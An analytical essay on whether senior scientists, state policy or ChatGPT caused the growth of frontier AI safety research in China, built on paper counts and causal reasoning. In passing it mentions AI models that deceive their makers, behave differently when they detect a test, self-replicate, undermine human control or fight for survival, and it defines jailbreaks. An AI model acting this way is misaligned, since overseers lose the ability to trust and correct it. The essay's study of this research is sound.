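# Did senior scientists or state policy cause the growth of AI safety research in China?

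## The growth to be explained and the three explanations for it

Frontier AI safety research is technical work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These risks include people using the systems to make weapons or attack computer networks, the systems deceiving the people who run them, and humans losing control of them. Chinese researchers published six or seven such papers a month in 2023 and 57 in April 2026.

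People who follow Chinese AI offer three explanations for the growth in safety research. Some of the country's most respected computer scientists warned in public that the risks were real. The Communist Party and the government bodies it directs wrote AI safety into high-level documents. And in November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew researchers everywhere to large language models (the text-generating systems behind such chatbots) and their faults. Because all this happened within a few years, it is hard to tell which of the three influenced Chinese researchers. The answer affects how durable the field is, since it may shrink if it depends on a few eminent people who then retire, or on official support that ends when the party's priorities change.

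### The paper counts

Almost every figure for this growth comes from Concordia AI, which its staff member Kwan Yee Ng described in *AI Policy in China* (2024) as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It published the first edition of its survey of the field in October 2023 under its earlier name, Concordia Consulting, and *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduced the summary. The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), reported nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from an average of 6 a month in the seven months before that. A news report, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), gives later figures of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, citing Concordia's July 2026 edition.

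In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Concordia's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, argues against the idea that China does not care about AI safety. A large and rising paper count supports this argument. But Concordia publishes its list of papers, so anyone can check the entries, and it has reported findings that do not fit the argument. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported an average of about 7 papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, and added that the steady rate through 2024 might mean that interest had leveled off.

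For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It kept only those about frontier models, which meant mainly large models and AI models for scientific research. It then sorted them by topic: alignment, or making a system's behavior benefit people; robustness against attacks and manipulation; "systemic safety", which includes cyberattacks and misuse in science; and monitoring, which includes tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain what happens inside a model.

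Concordia AI acknowledges that the restriction to frontier models leaves out many safety papers on smaller ones. The restriction also affects the growth rate. If a group studied attacks on small image classifiers in 2021 and attacks on chatbots in 2024, its later work would count as new frontier safety research, though the group had only moved its old question to a new kind of model. Some of the rise probably comes from such moves, but it is impossible to tell how much from the totals. Some of the work classed as Chinese was also done outside China. The 2024 edition lists the Responsible AI team of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among its key groups, while noting that researchers in the United States did the relevant work. Signals from Beijing would presumably influence those researchers less than they would a professor at Peking University.

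It is only partly clear whether the rules stayed the same between editions. Concordia changed at least one early on, when its list of key research groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024. The list shrank during a period of fast growth, mostly because Concordia had set a much higher bar for inclusion. The review of 2024 extended the same database to mid-December and kept the new definition of a key group. EconoTimes gives the 2025 and 2026 totals without the rules behind them, so continuity after 2024 is an assumption. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China* offers a loose check. Its host looked at Concordia's online database in mid-2026 and saw 50 to 60 papers a month. He described 2023 as "a couple" of papers a month and the rise as more than tenfold, but Concordia's published figures for 2023 are higher and imply a rise of eight or nine times.

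### What the arithmetic can bear

If a monthly count grows from N₁ to N₂ over m months at a constant rate g, then N₂ = N₁(1 + g)^m, so g = (N₂/N₁)^(1/m) − 1. The figure of 15 is a six-month average, so it belongs at the middle of that period, around the start of February 2024, rather than in May, when the report came out. That date is about sixteen and a half months before June 2025.

| Interval | Papers a month | Months | Implied growth a month |
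|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2023 to early February 2024 | 6 to 15 | 6.5 | about 15% |
| Early February 2024 to June 2025 | 15 to 36 | 16.5 | about 5.5% |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | 36 to 57 | 10 | about 4.7% |

At 5.5 percent a month output doubles in about thirteen months, and at 4.7 percent in about fifteen. (Someone who wrongly dated the figure of 15 to May 2024 would get 7 percent for the middle interval, and would see a slowdown that the data do not support.)

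The three main points, 15, 36 and 57, are not enough to show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. Output rose by 21 papers in each of the last two intervals, and the later interval was shorter, so growth sped up in papers per month but slowed slightly in percentage terms. The counts of 36 and 57 are also totals for single months, which vary by chance and with conference deadlines. If the underlying level in June 2025 was 42 papers rather than the 36 counted, growth fell from 6.4 percent a month to 3.1 percent. If it was 30, growth rose from 4.3 percent a month to 6.6 percent. A difference of six papers is about what chance alone would produce in a count of that size.

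Dating a cause is even harder, because growth was uneven and a line through only three points hides that. If output stayed at about 18 a month until December 2024 and reached 36 by the following June, it doubled in six months, growing about 12 percent a month, after a year of hardly growing. Either something changed in early 2025, or June was an unusual month, or Concordia began to count differently. The earlier rise looks just as abrupt. Output averaged 7 a month from April to December 2023 and 6 a month up to October, which implies roughly 10 a month in November and December. By early 2024 it was already 17 or 18. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded, but they put much of the early jump around the turn of the year.

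That jump came soon after October 2023, when scientists and the state made many statements. But a paper that appears in January has usually taken several months, so many of these projects must have begun before the statements. The database starts in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot be used to compare research before and after the release, or to show whether Chinese safety research was already growing in 2021 or 2022.

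### What counts as safety: the word anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so "AI anquan" covers both what English-speaking specialists generally call "AI safety" (protection against harm that AI systems might cause) and what they call "AI security" (protection of the systems themselves against theft or attack). *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes a third sense common in official use, "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's output.

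Regulators often give priority to this last sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Sample questions that circulated as a supplement to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Almost none of this work on AI anquan concerns loss of control.

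A count of papers or grants with the Chinese phrase in their titles would therefore mix research on deceptive models with research on censorship and data protection, and a campaign for stricter censorship could raise the count. Concordia avoids the worst of this problem by selecting papers by subject. It excludes data security, the protection of model files from theft, and the physical security of data centers. It includes misuse of AI for cyberattacks and resistance to adversarial attack, which could count as either safety or security.

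Some popular topics still fall on both sides of the border. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a question its developer wanted it to refuse, and a defense against jailbreaks works in much the same way whether the forbidden subject is nerve gas or Taiwan. The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has produced one test set with questions on biological and chemical harm and another that checks for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. So an official demand for anquan could increase the number of papers in Concordia's database even if the officials had only political content in mind. The state would then have caused some of the growth without sharing the scientists' worry.

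### Papers, groups, institutions and companies

The number of research groups has not grown in step with the number of papers. Concordia AI defines a key research group as one with at least one researcher who appears among the last two or three authors, the usual place for the person who guided the work, on at least three frontier safety papers. By that measure, the number of groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December, while the monthly paper count stayed flat. Concordia suggests that more researchers were making safety a main focus. But the database covered thirteen months in May and about twenty in December, so if the December list drew on all of them, part of the increase may have come from groups having more time to publish three papers. EconoTimes gives 28 groups for the 2026 edition, 20 of them at universities, so the number of groups then grew by a sixth while monthly output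 roughly tripled. Established groups may be writing more, or Concordia may have raised its threshold again.

The timing of new institutions depends on politics. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. That motive can explain why the association exists, but it explains little about why a doctoral student in Shanghai chose to study deception in language models in 2024.

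Company practice has changed least. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results that it could match to the model for 31 of them, and for nine of those the results were available at or before launch. Companies may test without publishing, and the 857 include models from years when few people anywhere expected such disclosure. Even so, whatever increased university papers eightfold did not lead most companies to publish test results, although 17 companies had signed safety commitments in December 2024. Some signatories, including DeepSeek, were missing when the industry restated those commitments in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About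 AI Safety?*.

An explanation that works for one of these outcomes may fail for another. A famous scientist's warning might well influence a laboratory's choice of topics without affecting a company's release schedule, whereas a registration rule could change the schedule but not the topics.

### The main events

Sheehan is the source for most of the dates up to July 2024, and Concordia's newsletter for most of the later ones.

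- 2021: Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University who also advises the government, co-authors a paper on catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence. In September an expert committee of the science ministry calls for AI to remain under human control.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- June 2023: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence holds a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists.
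- October 2023: the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Lan Xue join Western colleagues in a paper on extreme AI risks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, begin; by 2026 there had been five, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists them. Xi Jinping introduces the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.
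- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- July 2024: the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.
- September 2024: TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies sign safety commitments.
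- February 2025: CnAISDA launches.
- April 2025: the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, holds its first session devoted to AI since 2018, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reported.
- March 2026: a TC260 working group on AI safety holds its first meeting. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* names its chair as Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab.
- July 2026: Xi attends the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter also dates version 3.0 of the TC260 framework to that September.

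The order of events is limited evidence of what caused the growth. Scientists spoke before the top leadership did, but the science ministry's committee spoke in the same year as Gao. The most prominent scientific warning and Xi's initiative came within weeks of each other in October 2023. The Third Plenum and the TC260 framework both came in the year when paper output was flat, which is evidence against a quick effect but not a slow one.

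### Four causal terms

Suppose the number of people who cycle to work in a town doubled in a year. In the spring, the town's most trusted doctor urged everyone to cycle. In the summer, the council painted cycle lanes. The price of gasoline rose all year.

The doctor's effect is the difference between the number of cyclists the town got and the number it would have had if the doctor had kept quiet. Nobody can observe the second number, called the *counterfactual*, but a similar town where no doctor spoke up would help in estimating it.

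The price of gasoline is a *common shock*, something that affects everyone at once. It may have prompted the doctor's speech and the council's lanes, but people would have started cycling without either. It is also a *confounder*, which is anything that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them look causally linked. A cycling club would be another confounder if it had persuaded the doctor to speak and was also lending out bicycles.

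The lanes may be an independent cause of the new cycling. But if the council painted them because the doctor asked, they are a *mediator*, a step through which the doctor's advice took effect. The doctor would then share the credit for any new cyclists the lanes brought, since there would have been no lanes without the doctor.

In the Chinese case, ChatGPT is the obvious common shock, and the scientists may have influenced research through official policy. To that extent, the explanations that credit scientists and the state are compatible. If Yao and others persuaded officials, and officials then paid for research, both were necessary, and dividing the credit into percentages would mean little.

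### The three explanations

The case for the scientists starts with their authority over the people who do the research. Most of the key groups are in universities, where young researchers depend on senior people for supervision, jobs and good reviews. Machines escaping human control can sound like science fiction, and building a career on a topic that senior colleagues find silly is risky. That risk shrinks when Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, calls the problem serious. Senior academics also sit on the bodies that advise the government. Sheehan argues that they often have more influence on policy than their American peers, and that concern grew among the technical elite before it grew among policymakers. This explanation has to account for a delay, because Yao and Gao were already speaking about these risks around 2020 and 2021, while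 Sheehan himself places extreme risks at the margins of Chinese debate until ChatGPT appeared.

Those who credit the state can point out that it funds these same universities. American safety research grew up largely in nonprofits with private donors. China has almost no such nonprofits, and according to The Cognitive Revolution, professors on institutional career tracks do the equivalent work. They have good reason to read official documents closely, because they can learn from a phrase in a party decision that a subject is permitted, or that grants for it are likely to follow, well before any money arrives. Regulation also creates demand for research, since a company must pass a safety and security assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and somebody has to devise the tests. One problem with this explanation is that paper output had more than doubled before the Third Plenum.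 Another is that much of what the state demanded in the name of anquan ("safety") was control of content.

The remaining explanation is that the growth had no cause specific to China. ChatGPT gave researchers in every country a powerful new system to study, with failures that anyone could reproduce, and Chinese computer scientists, already numerous and strong in robustness research, studied it as their colleagues elsewhere did. The content of the Chinese papers fits this explanation. They often build on safety work from Western universities, and The Cognitive Revolution finds close Western parallels for a series of recent Chinese papers on self-replication, deception, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Western ideas about AI safety also reach China quickly. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential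 Chinese account on the messaging service WeChat summarized a long essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, a day after it came out. A student in Beijing could learn about AI safety from such reading without having heard of IDAIS or the Third Plenum.

Unlike the other two, this view predicts that Chinese output rose roughly in step with output elsewhere. If it rose much faster, the scientists or the state could account for the extra growth. If it only kept pace, they could still have contributed, because without them China might have fallen behind.

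## Worldwide growth in AI safety research as the baseline

Only the part of China's growth that exceeded the worldwide rise needs an explanation specific to China. The size of that part depends on how fast research grew in other countries, and the available counts differ.

### Growth at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three competitive annual machine learning conferences. For the post, a language model classified all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, using their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 of them as frontier safety and misalignment papers.

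| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers from a different set of conferences and got similar results, with 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent of the total.

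Chinese output did not rise faster than the conference totals. Concordia's monthly average grew about 2.6 times from 2023 to 2024, and its count for June 2025 was double the 2024 average. The conference totals grew 3.7 times and then doubled. The timing was also similar. Researchers submit papers to these conferences months in advance, so most of the 2024 papers date from the second half of 2023 and the first months of 2024, which is when Concordia's count jumped. That jump came just after the October 2023 statements by Andrew Yao and Xi Jinping, but safety research jumped at about the same time among researchers who had probably heard of neither statement.

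The comparison is loose because Concordia counts preprints as well as accepted papers, and because the post does not sort the conference papers by country, so its totals include papers by Chinese authors. If Chinese authors wrote a growing share of those papers, research elsewhere grew more slowly than the totals.

### China against the rest of the world

Let C be the number of Chinese safety papers in a year and R the number from the rest of the world. Between a starting year 0 and a final year 1,

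C₁/C₀ = (R₁/R₀) × [(C₁/R₁) / (C₀/R₀)]

Here R₁/R₀ is the general rise, and the bracketed term is the change in China's output relative to everyone else's. If Chinese output quadruples while output elsewhere doubles, the bracketed term equals 2, and the world trend does not explain that remaining factor of 2.

The best figures on the growth of AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. According to *AI safety*, a page of ETO's Research Almanac, 6,772 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an author at a Chinese organization. That was 12 percent of the world total, and Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period. American organizations had 11,829 articles, or 21 percent, and their output grew by 66 percent. The page gives no growth rate for the rest of the world, so comparing China's growth with the rest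 of the world's depends heavily on which estimate is used.

| Stand-in for the rest of the world | R₁/R₀ | Change in C/R |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1.66 | 2.8 |
| Nine other leading countries together | about 2.3 | about 2.0 |
| All other articles, at ETO's earlier world growth rate | about 4.05 | about 1.15 |

The nine countries are the rest of ETO's top ten: the United States, Germany, Britain, India, Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Japan. ETO gives each country's six-year total and growth rate but no yearly numbers, so the estimate assumes that each country's output grew by a constant percentage a year. Straight-line growth would give 2.2 instead of 2.3. The last row uses the 312 percent growth that ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported for all safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and assumes that growth a year later was similar.

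The last two rows differ widely because the ten leading countries account for little more than half of the articles. The rest come from smaller countries or list no author affiliation. The last row can be right only if this remainder grew roughly seven- to ninefold in five years. Smaller countries are unlikely to have grown that fast, but a rising number of articles without an affiliation could explain the increase. Some of those articles would then be Chinese, and the last row would understate China's gain.

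Shares from different ETO editions are not comparable, so they can't show whether China only kept pace with the rest of the world. China's share was 12 percent in all three editions, from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, to the latest, which covers 2019 to 2024. Over the same editions, the American share fell from 40 percent to 30 and then to 21. These shares imply about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023 and 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, but a six-year total cannot fall while yearly output is rising. The American share probably fell because ETO improved its affiliation data, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions. Growth rates within the latest edition are a better guide, and they suggest that Chinese output roughly doubled relative to that of other leading countries.

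That doubling is in safety research defined very broadly, since ETO includes almost anything related to AI safety or security, such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning. ETO finds the articles with a classifier trained on labels assigned by simple rules. Its *How we define AI safety* reports that the rules it kept were right at least 74 percent of the time. If Chinese output grew steadily, China produced about 2,000 of these articles in 2024, roughly ten times Concordia's count of frontier safety papers. ETO's data also stop in 2024, before most of the growth that Concordia recorded.

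One count for 2025 would show a much larger shift, if it is right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The term covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the American count fell from 788 to 394. The worldwide total rose from 1,278 to 1,521, so the count for all countries except China (R) fell from 956 to 709. On these figures, R fell by a quarter in a year, and the ratio of Chinese papers to all others (C/R) rose to 3.4 times its 2024 level.

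The apparent halving of American output in a year when the field grew by 19 percent seems more likely to come from a change in how the index assigns papers to countries than from a real decline. The index has revised these numbers before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 669 American and 268 Chinese papers for 2024, each about a sixth fewer than the revised figures, out of the same total of 1,278. Still, a real shift of even half this size would be important, because 2025 was the first full year after the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight.

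### China's AI research as a whole

China may have gained on other countries in safety research simply because it gained on them in AI research generally. We can check this by replacing R in the formula with A, the number of all Chinese AI papers. The growth of C is then the growth of A times the change in C/A, safety's share of Chinese AI papers.

Estimates of China's total AI research output vary widely. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024, citing a white paper focused on AI in science. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8 percent of about 258,000 English-language publications that year to China, or roughly 46,000, but it could not find a country for 39 percent of the total. It is safer to take the counts of Chinese safety articles and all Chinese AI articles from one database. ETO counts 459,932 Chinese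 AI articles from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 119 percent. The 4.65-fold growth in Chinese safety articles therefore comes about equally from 2.19-fold growth in Chinese AI research and a 2.12-fold rise in safety's share of it.

The same calculation works for the other countries that appear in both of ETO's top tens. The figures are multiples of the 2019 level.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety's share of AI articles |
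|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15.8 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| China | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| France | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Italy | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Britain | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| United States | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

China hardly stands out by this measure. Safety's share of AI research roughly doubled in both China and Japan, and grew almost as much in France. In India it grew fivefold, which Chinese scientists and party documents cannot explain. China's growth looks exceptional only when compared with the United States alone, where growth was low.

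The American figure partly reflects an early start. Over the six years, safety made up about 4.5 percent of American AI articles and 1.5 percent of Chinese ones. A country that starts with little safety research can double it more easily. Even after the rise, China devoted a smaller share of its AI research to safety than the United States did.

Measuring safety research relative to A removes one effect of the state. Beijing has promoted AI research for years through national plans, institutes and grants, and some of the researchers it funded went on to study safety. The party-state is therefore partly responsible for the number of safety papers, but for reasons that have little to do with its statements on safety. The change in C/A is more useful for judging whether those statements mattered, and up to 2024 it was close to the change in several countries without such statements.

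### How ChatGPT could have raised output everywhere

Before ChatGPT, warnings about severe AI risks mostly concerned systems that did not yet exist. After its release, any researcher could jailbreak a chatbot, describe the method and propose a defense. ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886 percent, so a large number of people were already working on the systems whose failures needed study.

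Safety research in ETO's broad sense grew by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period. The release coincides much better with the rise in frontier safety research. At the three conferences in the LessWrong post, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.7 percent in 2020 to 1.0 percent in 2022, then reached 4.2 percent by 2024. ChatGPT, as a common shock, can therefore account for an existing field's turn toward frontier models.

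University groups also needed models they could examine and modify. OpenAI did not publish the inner workings of ChatGPT, but other developers released open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. A group can retrain such a model to misbehave, attack it without a company's permission, or trace how it reaches an answer. Tracing how a model reaches an answer is called interpretability research. It requires access to the parameters and is the largest category in the LessWrong post, with 657 papers. Stanford HAI found that uploads of models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. This growing supply of models did not depend on Chinese policy toward safety, although Chinese companies released some of them.

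The conferences gave researchers a career reason to work on safety. Their acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 percent while the number of safety papers rose sharply, so a paper on jailbreaks was no longer an unusual choice. This mattered in China as well, where the national computing society publishes a list of the best conferences and journals. Most of the new authors had no ties to the organizations that built the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had links to a safety organization or funder that the post tracks, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. By then, much of the world's safety research came from ordinary academics, as it does in China.

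These academics can easily adopt each other's methods because they publish their papers and often their code. Min, Zhao and colleagues compared the topics of Chinese and American AI papers in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) to see how far Chinese research imitated American work. They found that China's time lag had disappeared by 2018, and credit open access to papers and algorithms, along with Chinese scientists who had worked abroad. Their study covers AI in general, so safety could have been an exception. If it was not, Chinese groups would have started studying jailbreaks and interpretability at about the same time as American groups, with or without encouragement from within China.

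### The pull of popular topics

The worldwide trend may even explain why Chinese output grew faster than output elsewhere, if Chinese researchers favour popular topics. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (September 2026) reported on a study of 118,000 AI papers from the start of 2025 to early 2026, by the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University. It found that research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered more of the field.

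Researchers who tend to move into popular topics will respond more strongly than others when a new topic becomes popular. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2 percent of AI researchers everywhere work on safety, and the topic's growing popularity raises that share to 4 percent abroad and 6 percent in China. Output doubles abroad and triples in China, so C/R rises by half without a warning from senior scientists or a change in state policy. The same tendency would explain why China did comparatively little safety research while the topic was obscure.

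It is uncertain whether this happened. Caixin's article names reasoning, reinforcement learning, and AI agents as popular topics, but not safety. It adds that model evaluation has become a research subject in its own right. Much safety work consists of evaluating models and agents, so the overlap could be large. If Chinese researchers crowd into the same topics because grants and promotions reward the subjects officials favor, then those topics are popular partly because of the state. The crowding would then be a result of the state's influence, not a separate explanation.

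### What the rest of the world cannot show

Judging by the worldwide trend, Chinese safety research would have grown even without warnings from Yao or a phrase in a party decision, and the figures support this. The trend is a weaker explanation for China's rising share of the research. Growth in Chinese AI research and researchers' attraction to popular topics may explain much of the rise up to 2024, but they would not easily explain a jump like the one in Stanford HAI's figures for 2025.

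Subtracting foreign growth from Chinese growth also does not isolate the effect of Chinese causes, because the worldwide trend brought foreign warnings and policy into China. Western scientists' arguments reached their Chinese colleagues through joint papers and meetings, and the Chinese government signed a declaration at the British summit in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment described concern spreading from China's elite scientists to its policymakers. If ChatGPT and the foreign debate set off that spread, the worldwide trend affected Chinese research through the scientists and the state.

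Chinese scientists also influenced AI safety work abroad. Governments at the British summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (second edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). China nominated a member of the report's expert panel. Yao and his Tsinghua University colleague Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was one of the writers. If Yao helped make AI safety respectable abroad, subtracting the worldwide trend from China's growth also removes some of his influence.

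Eminent scientists in other countries also warned of severe risks, and Britain and the United States founded safety institutes before China launched its counterpart. Growth abroad therefore resulted from both ChatGPT and those warnings and policies, and nobody knows how much growth ChatGPT alone would have caused. So even if Chinese research had only grown as fast as research abroad, the warnings and policies in China might have had about as much effect as those elsewhere.

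## Warnings by senior Chinese scientists

Since about 2020, some of China's most eminent computer scientists have said publicly that severe AI risks are real and deserve research. It is harder to tell whether these statements led to more research, partly because many of the people who signed them were already doing it.

### Who said what, and when

The concern is older than ChatGPT. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), had already published an article in 2015 on whether machines could surpass the human brain. He thought they could and was mostly hopeful about it, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of the scientists who speak most often about safety.

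Huang and Wen Gao wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) with five others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most mental work as well as people can. The paper traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous "consciousness" that people cannot control. It proposes judging an AGI by its abilities, motives and behavior, and recommends work on interpretable models and on giving AGI human values. Its best-known passage warns that if an AI sets off an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself, the default result will be catastrophic. The proposals are less impressive. As the essay on the three scientists points out, the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instill human values, then a paragraph later calls this extremely difficult.

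The paper, the best-known early warning by Chinese scientists, appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that also funded it through one of its advisory projects on AI security.

A few others spoke about AI safety before ChatGPT was released. Sheehan dates Andrew Yao's first public remarks on the subject to around 2020. In the same year, the network security expert Fang Binxing warned that AI systems defending their "right to survive" might fight human beings (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines' intelligence was still rudimentary.

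In 2023 Chinese scientists began signing international statements. Huang and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, with more than 370 signatories. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified the three Chinese signatories as Zeng and two Tsinghua University scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, and did not list Yao or Gao.

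Yao's most prominent warning came that October in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he co-wrote with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Lan Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. The group estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Of all the statements, this one is the most useful to someone looking for a research topic, because it lists open problems, including how to supervise systems that produce false but convincing output, test models for dangerous abilities, and recognize a model that behaves well only during testing. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

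Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also convened the first IDAIS meeting that month, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* contains the statements and signatories of the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) contains those of the fifth.

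| Meeting | Main message | Chinese signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Governments must coordinate on safety research and governance | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI should copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Yao, Huang Tiejun (BAAI), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), the head of the developer Zhipu AI |
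| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good"; states should prepare for emergencies | Yao, Yang Yaodong, Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Lab) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some existing systems already show a tendency to undermine their makers' control | Yao, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Lab), Pan Xudong (Fudan University) |
| London, April 2026 | Within a year, people with few resources could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |

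The scientists made similar arguments in China. According to Concordia AI, Gao wrote in two party newspapers in late 2023 that AGI could lead to human extinction. In June 2025 Yao warned that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety organization. Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhou Bowen also sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) from Singapore AISI.

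### Making the topic respectable

The Center for AI Safety wrote its one-sentence statement to make the worst risks easier to discuss and to show worried people how many others shared their concern.

If the statements had this effect in China, researchers who had not published on safety should have started to afterwards, and some should have cited the statements to justify their choice of topic. Concordia AI did add four newcomers to its list of key research groups between October 2023 and May 2024. But its survey doesn't cover what their papers cite, so they could have been responding to Yao, to ChatGPT or to a foreign paper.

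The citations that are easy to check are to foreign works. The 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their coauthors cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and other American researchers, and two popular Western books on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Zhou has promoted a "45-degree law", the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability. He first presented it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph. Chinese students could read the same works, so sharing an idea with a senior Chinese scientist is poor evidence that they learned it from him or her.

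Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied how AI models reach their decisions, told the magazine Sixth Tone that awareness of AI safety among Chinese researchers had risen "noticeably" over the past year (*AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*, 2024). But he spent less than 30 percent of his own time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding, and he did not expect the work to help his career. He spoke about three months after Yao's paper and the first IDAIS statement. If Fu's experience was typical, the warnings had made safety better known but had not yet made it a good career choice.

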